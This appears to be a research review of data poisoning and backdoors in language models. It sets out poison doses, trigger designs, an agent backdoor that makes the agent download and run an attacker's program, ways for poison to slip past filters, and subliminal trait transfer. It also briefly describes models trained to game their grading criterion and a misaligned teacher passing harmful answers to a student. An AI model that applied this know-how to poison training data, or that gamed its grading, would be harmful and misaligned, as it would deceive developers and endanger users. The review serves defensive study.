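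One task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. The attacker could add poisoned images equal to 30 per cent of the clean ones, and the filter removed images too far from the average 1 or the average 7. When the filter used the true averages, fixed before the attack, the calculation guaranteed an error of at most 7 per cent, and no attack tested raised it above 4 per cent. When the filter calculated the averages from the poisoned data, an attack raised the error to 40 per cent, because the poison shifted the averages and the filter accepted images it would otherwise have rejected. With up to 5 per cent poison, even the filter that used the poisoned averages kept the damage small.

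This gap is a strong reason to build filters from data that an attacker cannot reach. A fixed filter can still fail, particularly on text. On IMDB film reviews, 3 per cent poison raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent, even though the filter used the true averages. The reviews contained almost 90,000 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film. Steinhardt and colleagues think this made it easier for the attacker to add text that passed the filter.

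The bounds assume that the dataset is large enough for training error to match error on new data, and that the filter does not remove much important clean data. They hold only for convex losses, which excludes neural networks. The calculation also needs the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for comparing defences at the design stage, not for certifying a deployed system. The bounds limit only the average error, not the error on any one subject.

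The same three researchers then tested five kinds of outlier removal in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). Existing attacks that ignored the filters failed, but attacks designed with the filters in mind succeeded, again with 3 per cent poisoned data. They raised a spam detector's error from 3 to 24 per cent and the error on film reviews from 12 to 29 per cent. Poisoned examples that each looked normal could do this damage together. The attacker in these tests knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure, which is more than most real attackers would know. Still, the results show that a filter's success against older attacks is poor evidence that it is safe against an attacker who adapts to it.

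Some filters have done badly on language models too. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested a filter on 10,000 fine-tuning examples, 1 per cent of which were poisoned. The filter discarded the half of the data that the model fitted worst, which removed 48 per cent of the poison, about as much as deleting half the examples at random. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports poison in fine-tuning data that survived 11 defences applied to the data. The poison's effect depended on the share of examples that were poisoned rather than the number.

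### Detecting attacks that work

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* gives a detection guarantee that covers only successful attacks. The test compares a model trained on data known to be clean with a model trained on a suspect version of that data. Each model produces a list of plausible labels for the same item. With a threshold of 5 per cent, a label is left off the list if at most 5 per cent of the reference examples fit their own labels as badly as the item fits that label. The test flags the item if the two lists have no label in common.

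Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify any aeroplane with a small coloured patch as a car. By the paper's definition, the attack is effective on a given picture if the clean model's list excludes "car", "car" fits the picture worse than "aeroplane" does, and the poisoned model's list contains only "car". The two lists then have nothing in common, so the test flags the picture.

Under the theorem, the lists would rarely fail to overlap if both datasets were clean. If the datasets are independent, and the order of examples within each does not matter, the correct label appears on both lists with probability at least (1 − ε)², where ε is the threshold. With a threshold of 5 per cent, the lists therefore fail to overlap at most 9.75 per cent of the time. According to the paper, the test can classify attacks better than guessing, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power.

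Much of this guarantee comes from how it defines an effective attack. An attack that makes "car" the most likely answer but leaves "aeroplane" on the poisoned model's list is not effective at that threshold, although it may still achieve the attacker's goal. The experiments, which used only images, show that this gap between the definition and the attacker's goal matters. Against strong attacks on CIFAR-10, the test missed between 1 and 2 per cent of pictures with the trigger and raised false alarms on no more than 1.6 per cent of clean ones. At the lowest poison rate, the attack still worked on 69 per cent of pictures, and the test missed 48 per cent. On traffic signs, the test missed an attack with an 88 per cent success rate between 27 and 44 per cent of the time, depending on the threshold.

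The test also requires a clean reference dataset, a fixed set of labels, a model trained on each version of the data, and an item that contains the trigger. Someone certifying a web crawl usually doesn't have all of these. The test's formal definition covers attackers who alter existing examples, but people who poison the web can also publish new pages. According to the paper, its framework can detect some attacks that add examples, but the paper does not define success for these attacks, so the guarantee does not cover them.

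The result is compatible with the impossibility proofs because it relies on more assumptions. Pichler and colleagues' undetectable attack does not affect the trained model, so it would not count as effective here. The availability of a clean reference dataset is the kind of assumption that Khaddaj and colleagues consider necessary for telling planted features from natural ones. If tennis balls already mislead a model trained on the reference data, they will mislead the other model in the same way, and the test will not flag them.

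The comparison can therefore show only what has changed since the reference data were collected, and many changes to the web are honest. After an election, a model trained on older pages and one trained on newer pages might each give a single, different name for the prime minister. The test would flag the question, and someone would still have to check whether the new pages were poisoned or up to date.

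## Training experiments: how little poison is enough and why it can look harmless

A certificate that tolerates 200 poisoned examples is useful only if an attacker needs more than 200. None of the theorems gives the number an attacker needs to poison a language model, so researchers measure it by training models on data they have poisoned themselves.

### The same number of documents at every size

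In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to test whether poisoning a larger dataset takes more poison. Earlier pretraining studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, which would be an enormous amount of text for the largest models.

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that much text, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and repeated every run with three random seeds.

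The poison trained the model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared, which is a simple kind of backdoor. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the phrase and a stretch of random tokens. To test for the backdoor, Souly and colleagues had the models continue 300 passages with and without the phrase. They compared the continuations' perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

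| Parameters | Standard training set | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | 100 documents | 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | No backdoor | Backdoor |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.001% | No backdoor | Backdoor |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% | No backdoor | Backdoor |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | No backdoor | Backdoor |

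With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity had risen by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training. In every run, the backdoor also appeared after the model had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came in between.

More clean text could weaken the poison, while larger models learn from fewer examples, so the two effects might have cancelled each other out here. In the extra runs, which help to separate these effects, models with 600 million parameters needed about the same number of poisoned documents whether they trained on half or twice the standard amount of text. Dilution alone therefore seems to do little against this backdoor.

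This is consistent with the theorem about averages, in which a fixed number of poisoners loses influence as honest users join, because that theorem applies to the average over everybody's data. Clean documents hardly ever contain the trigger phrase, so they provide almost no evidence about what should follow it. The attacker wrote nearly all the training text on that narrow subject, as in the example of the obscure accounting program.

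Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. They resumed training Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent, the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta chatbot, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

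The backdoor in the main experiment only made models produce gibberish, which is about the simplest behaviour a backdoor can have. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. In the Pythia experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

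They also put the poisoned documents straight into the dataset. A real attacker first has to get them there, and measurements of crawling and filtering show that much planted text never makes it in. The AI company Anthropic, which took part in the study, considers this the attacker's main difficulty. It points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make that page longer.

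### What a fixed count means for a filter

Suppose first that an attack needs to poison 0.1 per cent of the documents. In a dataset of one billion, that is one million documents, so an attacker who plants 1.5 million fails if a filter catches more than a third of them. If the dataset grows to ten billion documents, the attacker needs ten million, and the same 1.5 million would fail even without a filter.

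If the attack needs only 250 documents, filtering is much harder. In the earlier example, 1,000 of the 100,000 planted documents got past a filter with 99 per cent recall, four times as many as the attack needs. The attack failed in the experiments with 100 documents, and to let through only that many, the filter would need a recall of 99.9 per cent. A larger dataset does not lower the recall required, but the same false positive rate then removes more good documents.

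Checking the flagged documents by hand would not help much. If 250 poisoned documents are hidden among a billion, a filter that catches all 250 with a false positive rate of 1 per cent also flags about 40,000 good documents for each poisoned one.

Filtering still forces the attacker to plant many more documents. To get 250 past a filter with 99 per cent recall, the attacker has to plant 25,000, and at 99.9 per cent recall, 250,000. But these figures may not hold against an attacker who adapts to the filter.

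Poisoning doesn't always take a fixed number of examples. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (Draganov et al.) describes a fine-tuning attack in which the poisoned share of the data mattered. With that share at 40%, 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000.

The share of corrupted data also affects a model's general quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a controlled share of the training tokens and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law, so halving the corrupted share reduced the damage by about the same factor whatever the starting share. That factor changed with model size and over the course of training.

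Halder and colleagues also proved that if the training objective responds smoothly to corruption, the damage near the best clean model should normally grow with the square of the corrupted share of the data. But the exponents they measured were not whole numbers. They suggest that rare but informative examples cause this, and they demonstrate the mechanism in a simplified model with an exact solution.

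How much bad content a dataset builder should aim to remove therefore depends on whether "bad" means low-quality or malicious. Removing most low-quality text brings most of the benefit, but a filter can remove nearly all malicious text and still leave enough for a simple backdoor.

### Poison that survives later training

After pretraining, builders fine-tune a model on examples of good answers, and then usually on pairs of better and worse answers, to make it helpful and teach it to refuse dangerous requests. This later training uses smaller datasets that builders can check more carefully, and one might hope it removes any harmful behavior the model learned from the web.

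Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested this with models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned, and then went through both kinds of later training on clean data. The researchers tried four attacks, all written as conversations between a user and an assistant.

| What the poison teaches | Needs a trigger? | Effect after the later training |
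|---|---|---|
| Answering with gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of answers were gibberish |
| Repeating confidential instructions | Yes | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a known extraction method |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |
| Preferring a product or a false fact | No | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

The third attack failed because the models never learned to give coherent answers to harmful requests, so later training had nothing to remove. This offers defenders little reassurance, because Zhang and colleagues think teaching this behaviour may only take more poison or more capable models.

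The fourth attack is the closest to planting flattering product reviews. It needs no trigger, so it affects every user who asks about the product. A builder could also find it in an ordinary conversation by asking the right question, but there are a great many products to ask about.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the gibberish attack with less poison. The attack clearly survived at 0.001 per cent of the data, or one million tokens, but not at a tenth of that, so the threshold in their experiment was between 100,000 and one million tokens. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, the threshold was between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000 tokens (250 documents). The two studies used different models and differently written poison, so the rough agreement is encouraging but could be partly luck.

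Zhang and colleagues expect that a filter for improbable text might catch the gibberish, but that most filters would probably miss the attacks on confidential instructions and on beliefs, which use normal English. They did not test this. If they are right, the attack known to need the least poison is also one of the easiest to filter out, and the figure of 250 documents understates how well filters work. The models also trained on only about 5 per cent of the dataset that a full run would use, which may affect how well they learn and retain the poison.

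### Planting a command in an agent

An agent is a model whose output a computer carries out as actions, so a backdoor in one can do more damage than a backdoor that produces gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models based on Alibaba's Qwen3 design from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned. They then used three further stages of training, all on clean data, to turn the models into agents that type commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

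One trigger was an unusual string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was an ordinary-looking string that occurs naturally in file locations on the target's own computers, so the attacker does not have to do anything after the training data are collected. The table gives the results for the second trigger. Hu and colleagues had each agent respond to every test prompt 32 times and, for their headline figure, counted the attack as successful if any of the 32 responses contained the attacker's command.

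| Parameters | Success in at least one of 32 tries | Range over three training runs | Success in a single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |

Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 tries works makes sense for an attacker who can wait while many users run the agent many times. The last column gives the risk of a single command. With the unusual string, the largest model's success rate over 32 tries was much lower, at 10.5 per cent.

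Ordinary testing did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. At the largest size, poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent and clean models 58.3 per cent. After the later training, the poisoned models never produced the attacker's command on a standard set of command-line tasks. On tasks that resembled the attack but lacked the trigger, they produced it in at most 0.06 per cent of responses.

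Some of the poison imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command, while the rest stated the connection between trigger and command in what looked like routine technical documents. At the largest size, the conversations achieved only 3.2 per cent over 32 tries, compared with 92.7 per cent for the documents. A filter that looks for suspicious conversations would therefore miss the more effective kind.

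However, the attack needed far more text than the gibberish backdoor. At 0.1 per cent, the dataset contained about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as the 250 in the study by Souly and colleagues. Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, and the success rate was zero at every size. The two results are compatible because running a particular command after three rounds of further training is a more demanding behaviour than producing noise. The figure of 250 documents therefore should not be applied to every backdoor.

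Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall against such attacks, but their own tests with less poison are more encouraging. In one series of runs with the largest model and the unusual string, the attack's success rate over 32 tries was 20 per cent with the full amount of poison, 0.8 per cent with 50,000 documents and 1.4 per cent with 2,500. In that series, a filter that caught 90 per cent of the poison would have prevented most of the harm. This evidence is weak because each amount was tested in only one training run. In another run, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and a smaller dataset, 50,000 poisoned documents produced a success rate of 20.8 per cent. Hu and colleagues did not test the more effective trigger with amounts between 2,500 and 500,000 documents.

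The rise with model size is worrying because commercial models are much larger than 4 billion parameters. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar trend for poisoned fine-tuning data across 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. But Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of size for most of their attacks, so the trend may depend on the behaviour the attacker wants.

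### Lists of numbers that change a model

In most of these experiments, the poisoned documents contained the unwanted behaviour, and a reader who knew what to look for could have found it. In *Winter Soldier* (2026), El-Mhamdi and three colleagues computed poisoned text that taught a model a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither the prompt nor the response appeared anywhere in the training data. They had to poison less than 0.005 per cent of the tokens. The paper presents this as a way for the owner of a dataset to detect whether someone has trained a model on it, but the result also means that a search for the unwanted text can find nothing even when the dataset is poisoned.

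Subliminal learning is a stranger case. Alex Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025 and published their results in *Nature* in 2026. One model, the teacher, passes a trait to another, the student, through text that has nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the usual procedure:

1. The researchers instruct the teacher to love a certain animal, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
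2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators in the requested format.
3. The researchers fine-tune the student on the remaining lists, without telling it about the animal.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that, in the original experiments, students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent when the teacher had no favourite. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. In another experiment, the teacher was misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful answers. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with negative associations from its lists, but students trained on the rest still produced harmful answers.

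The filter in these experiments removed everything it was designed to remove. A person reading the lists would find only numbers and no mention of owls. If the trait is in the data at all, it is in slight preferences for some numbers over others, and those preferences convey the trait only to certain models.

Subliminal learning works mainly when teacher and student are the same model, for example two copies of GPT-4.1. Researchers have not settled why. One explanation that Nief and colleagues discuss is that tokens are entangled inside a model, so raising the probability of one unavoidably raises the probability of certain unrelated ones. If a preference for owls makes some numbers slightly more likely in the teacher, then training an identical student to produce those numbers may also push it towards owls. A model with different parameters would have different entanglements, so training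 it on the same numbers would have a different effect.

This condition limits the danger for web crawls, because a new model pretrained from random starting values does not share a starting point with the models that wrote the web's machine-generated text. The risk is greater for a company that fine-tunes a model on text from another copy of the same model, particularly if nobody has examined that copy for unwanted traits.

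The effect occurs with ordinary text as well as numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes teacher models that preferred a particular animal but paraphrased text faithfully. The preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points in students trained on paraphrases of unrelated text, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference. A filter that looks for text in favour of dolphins would not catch this. The paper suggests that provenance may still help, since a builder who knows which model wrote a text can test that model for unwanted traits.

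*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning of animal preferences in every task it tested, including eight new ones, but the strength varied widely. In a summarisation task, a preference for whales passed to the student almost every time and a preference for giraffes never did. The paper also presents a defence that identified and prevented the transfer without making the student worse at its task. The hidden signal can therefore be detected in principle, at least for simple preferences.

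Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They used LoRA, an inexpensive method of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model and leaves its original parameters unchanged. Transmission was strongest with a medium-sized addition and disappeared when they fine-tuned all of the model's parameters. It also depended on the instructions that come before a conversation. In one experiment, a student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of answers when those instructions matched those in its training, and in 13 per cent when they were missing. Without any training on the lists, the rate was 9 per cent.

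### Poison that needs clean data to work

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) reports cases in which adding clean data made the poison work. Clean data would be expected to weaken the poison or, as in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, make no difference. The effect is named after homeopathy, whose practitioners believe that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

Clarke and colleagues' main experiment builds on subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German. The teacher then continued 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name, which served as the trigger. A filter kept only lists of whole numbers in the requested format, so the training data contained no German. The researchers then fine-tuned another copy of Qwen3-8B on these lists and asked it ordinary questions in English.

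The student never answered in German after training on the 5,000 lists alone. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or none. A new student trained on the combined lists answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a question mentioned the trigger name, and never otherwise.

Longer training does not explain the difference. Clarke and colleagues trained a student on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the full mixture had taken, and it gave no German answers. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German answers at most 4 per cent of the time.

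They also kept the training set at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The rate of German answers peaked at 58.7 per cent when 30 per cent of the lists were poisoned, and was zero both when all were clean and when all were poisoned.

Three further experiments show that the effect does not depend on subliminal learning. In the first, the poisoned examples were outdated bird names from an 1838 book, and the clean ones were names from the same book that are still in use. In the second, the poisoned examples showed an assistant that games the criterion for judging its work instead of doing the task properly. The third used a small image classifier, and the poisoned examples were handwritten digits with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label. The table gives the results for inputs that contained the trigger.

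| Poisoned examples | Behaviour counted | Without clean contrast | With clean contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Answers in German | 0% | 72% |
| Obsolete bird names | Answers in the manner of the 19th century | 8% | 72% |
| Gaming the criterion | Misaligned answers | 7% | 16% |
| Mislabelled digits with a patch | Other digits with a patch classified as 7 | 10% | 61% |

The result on misaligned answers is the most relevant to safety and also the weakest. The trigger was an instruction that openly asked the model to do whatever would pass the grading. Developers sometimes add such instructions during training so that the model connects the bad behaviour with the instruction and behaves well without it. When the student trained only on poisoned examples, 6.7 per cent of its answers under this instruction were misaligned, against 4.3 per cent for the untrained model. When clean examples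 made up 80 per cent of the data, the rate was 15.7 per cent under the instruction and 4.5 per cent under a normal one. Clarke and colleagues report each run at its highest point during training, so the rates are somewhat higher than they would be at the end.

The clean examples have to resemble the poisoned ones. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the student gave no German answers. In the experiment on misaligned answers, general instructions (9.7 per cent) had a smaller effect than matching examples, and mathematical word problems (6.0 per cent) had none.

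### How contrast shifts the blame

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression that attributes the German trait to two features of each example, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger name. The two always occur together in the poisoned examples, so the data can't be used to tell which of them goes with German. The attribution then depends on a penalty for moving away from the original model, which is smaller for the task because the task takes up most of the prompt and the name is only one word. But the test questions are not about numbers, so whatever the model has learned about the task does not show up in the test.

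Let n be the number of poisoned examples and m the number of clean ones. In the regression, the penalty works like extra examples without the trait: a of them contain only the task, and c contain only the name. If the clean examples match the poisoned ones exactly except for the name, the strength of the trait in response to the name alone is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + m))

Clarke and colleagues set a to 50 and c to 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, c/n is 0.3 and c/(a + m) is 30, so L is 1/31.3, or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples lowers c/(a + m) to 0.015 and raises L to 1/1.315, or about 0.76. The same regression gives the weight on the task.

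| Clean examples | Weight on the task | Weight on the name |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

Every clean example shows the task done without German, which makes the task a worse explanation for the German and leaves the name as the only good one. The formula also fits the finding that a backdoor needs a minimum amount of poison. With 50 poisoned examples, c/n is 30, and L stays near 0.03 however many clean examples the builder adds. In the experiment with 100,000 clean lists, the student needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the backdoor.

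The regression leaves some results unexplained. It predicts that poisoned examples alone should never have much effect, but about 50,000 of them were enough to teach German to Gemma-3-4b-it, a small model from Google. The choice of training algorithm also mattered in ways that the regression does not account for. Clarke and colleagues therefore call the regression a simplified hypothesis.

Clarke and colleagues tested only two language models, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, using poison they had built for the purpose. Nearly all of these experiments used LoRA. When they fine-tuned all the parameters of the smaller model, it learned to answer in German, but in most runs it stopped doing so later in training. They have not tested pretraining. A web crawl would contain plenty of clean pages to provide contrast, but also a great deal of unrelated text, and nobody knows which would matter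 more.

### When every part passes inspection

Some certificates remain valid when a builder combines datasets. If neither of two datasets contains a forbidden string, no document in the combined dataset contains it. But these experiments show that two datasets can each have no harmful effect on a model and still cause harm when combined. The 5,000 poisoned lists produced no German answers by themselves, and neither did clean lists. A builder who trained a test model on each set separately would have approved both and then created the backdoor by combining them.

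Whether data is harmful also depends on the model trained on it. Training on number lists generated by a teacher model with a preference for owls can change another copy of that teacher but leave a different model unchanged. A builder therefore cannot tell whether such data is harmful without knowing which model will be trained on it and what else will be in that model's training data.

A builder might try to find the examples responsible for a backdoor by removing data and retraining. In the German experiment, removing the poisoned lists would eliminate the backdoor, but so would removing the clean ones. The test would therefore also flag 100,000 lists that an unaltered model wrote in reply to ordinary requests.

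Testing the model trained on the full mixture avoids this problem, but only if the test prompts include the trigger. Clarke and colleagues also suggest that builders who combine data from several sources remove or standardise features that mark the source, such as templates and tags, before mixing. This would remove some accidental triggers, though they have not tested it, and it would not remove a trigger that an attacker had written into the text.

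## Measurements of what filters catch and miss

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers put the poison directly into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often text planted in web comments would make it through crawling, text extraction and filtering.

### From a web comment to a training set

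A comment section lets a stranger put text on someone else's site. In their HALFLIFE analysis, Graf and colleagues split the route from a comment to a training set into stages, measured the share that passes each stage, and multiplied the shares.

They searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. In saved copies of such pages, they replaced the real comments with planted question-and-answer comments averaging 37.5 words. They then extracted the text with a widely used program and applied the filters from Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

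| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all crawled pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5 per cent of the comments that reached them. An attacker who wanted 250 documents in the training set, enough for a simple backdoor in training experiments, would have to try about 190,000 random pages. Only about 6,300 of those would have comments, so the attacker would need to post about 25 comments for each one that gets through. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could easily do this.

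The filters score whole pages, so whether a comment survives depends mostly on the page around it. Real comments survived filtering 7.2 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate for planted comments. Graf and colleagues also had a language model reword planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which versions had survived, but the survival rate did not rise significantly. One comment that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, and the quality score in that test was about 300 times the cut-off.

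These figures come from a simulation in which Graf and colleagues posted comments only on test sites on their own computers, to avoid harming real sites. The estimate may be too high, because real sites may have moderators and spam protection that a saved page does not reveal, and only 23 per cent of the pages with comments accepted them from people without an account. But 5.5 per cent is an average over pages that the attacker did not choose. An attacker who knew which sites usually pass the filters might do better, though Graf and colleagues do not say how much better. They also tested only one set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter or looser ones.

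Advertisements turned out not to be a useful route for attackers. Like comments, they put an outsider's text on other people's pages, and anyone can buy them. But Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. In 93 per cent of the slots, they found only an empty placeholder, because the advertisement loads when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl does not run it. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the slots filled, but usually inside a sealed frame that text extraction can't read. About 6 per cent contained readable text, none of it written by an advertiser.

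### What rewriting and later training remove

Some builders have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poison that has already passed every filter. They had a model paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, then checked what poison remained.

| Planted text | What they looked for | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|
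| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeated instructions after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The answer | 70.0% |
| Claim that one product beats another | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting destroys odd strings but keeps meanings, so it is a strong defence against the gibberish backdoor. With a survival rate of 1.2 per cent, the attacker would have to post more than half a million comments instead of 6,300. Rewriting usually leaves a false claim in fluent English intact, and might even make it easier to read.

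Fluent claims have a different weakness, which is that their effect fades. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing comments that favoured one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped. A neutral model would score about 50 per cent. After pretraining, they fine-tuned every model on clean examples of instructions and good answers, a step called instruction tuning. The largest model scored as follows.

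| Poisoned share of tokens | After pretraining | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect after instruction tuning, and the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. The poison in these runs used the labels "User" and "Assistant", which a filter could easily look for. Poison without labels worked about as well at first, but after instruction tuning it had no effect on the largest model.

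This is more reassuring than the result of Zhang and colleagues, who found that a preference for a product survived later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two studies used different models and different later training, and neither result necessarily applies to a commercial chatbot. The lowest dose in the table is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length that Graf and colleagues used. At their survival rates, an attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments to get that many into the training set, for a shift of about two percentage points in the finished model. Smaller doses might also work, but nobody tested them here.

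### Catching poison that does not hide

Simple filters have done very well against some elaborate poison. *Winter Soldier* taught models a secret response that never appeared in the training data, and also tested whether filters could remove the poisoned text. An off-the-shelf quality classifier from NVIDIA rated every poisoned sample as low quality. According to the paper, a filter for improbable text would have worked too. These results are unsurprising, since the poison consists of unrelated words and word fragments strung together.

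Recall depends on the attack as much as on the filter. The classifier's recall was 100 per cent on this poison, but the researchers had made no effort to disguise it, and they say that further work could make it harder to detect. An adaptive attacker can download the same classifier, run it on each candidate text and publish only what passes. The classifier might then catch very little, as outlier removal did in the tests of Koh and colleagues.

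However, an attacker who has to make poison read like ordinary prose has fewer texts to choose from, and those texts may have less effect on the model. For example, it is hard to train a backdoor that produces gibberish without including gibberish in the training data. In the experiments of Graf and colleagues, the most natural-looking comments were also the ones whose effect disappeared after instruction tuning. A filter that an attacker can evade may therefore still rule out the most efficient attacks.

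Many detectors need a reference set, a small collection of data known to be clean, to learn what normal data look like. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when a little poisoned data gets into the reference set. With 100 clean reference pictures from CIFAR-10, one detector caught 99.95 per cent of the poisoned pictures. When one of the 100 was poisoned, it caught 3.11 per cent, while random guessing would have caught 50 per cent.

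Other defences were also fragile. One method for repairing a model with a backdoor cut the attack's success rate to about 13 per cent when its reference set was clean, but the rate was 82 per cent when eight of the set's 1,000 pictures were poisoned. A method for training on wrongly labelled data coped better, losing about nine percentage points of accuracy when 20 of its 100 reference pictures had wrong labels.

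Having people check the reference set helped only partly. They were good at spotting pictures with the wrong label, although they missed some. When the attacker had slightly altered the picture and left the label correct, the checkers did little better than chance. Zeng and colleagues instead propose an automatic method. It searches for a way to divide the data so that a model trained on one part does badly on the other, on the theory that poison makes the two parts differ. In a wide range of tests on pictures, the subsets it selected contained no poison. Those tests used known attacks, so they are weak evidence of how the method would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

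An uncontaminated reference sample may be easier to get from a web dataset if the poison is rare. If 250 documents in a billion are poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 has a 99.75 per cent chance of containing none of them. The sample would still be full of ordinary spam and errors, so it could serve as a reference only for a detector of rare planted text. If a builder takes the references from a popular site that anyone can edit, attackers can concentrate on that site rather than the whole web.

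### Searching for 250 documents in a billion

Suppose a dataset of one billion documents contains 250 bad ones, and the builder has a filter with a recall of 99 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. These would be excellent figures for a text filter. The filter flags 247 or 248 of the bad documents and leaves the other two or three in the dataset. It also flags about a million good documents, so roughly one flagged document in 4,000 is bad.

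Losing a million good documents out of a billion hardly matters. If the builder wanted to recover them, a hundred people reading one document a minute could review all the removed documents in about a month of full-time work. However, they would have to recognise the poison, and the two or three poisoned documents that the filter missed would not be among the ones they read.

No one can certify that the filtered dataset is clean. If the filter has a 1 per cent chance of missing each bad document, independently of the others, it has an 8 per cent chance of catching all 250. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the filter would need a recall of about 99.98 per cent. Even if it caught all 250, the builder would not know that none were left, because the builder does not know how many there were originally.

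Yet the filter has probably stopped the attack, since even 100 poisoned documents were too few in the experiments of Souly and colleagues.

The attacker can respond by planting more documents or by making them harder to catch.

| Bad documents planted | Recall | Bad documents left | Good documents lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 99% | 2 or 3 | 1 million |
| 25,000 | 99% | 250 | 1 million |
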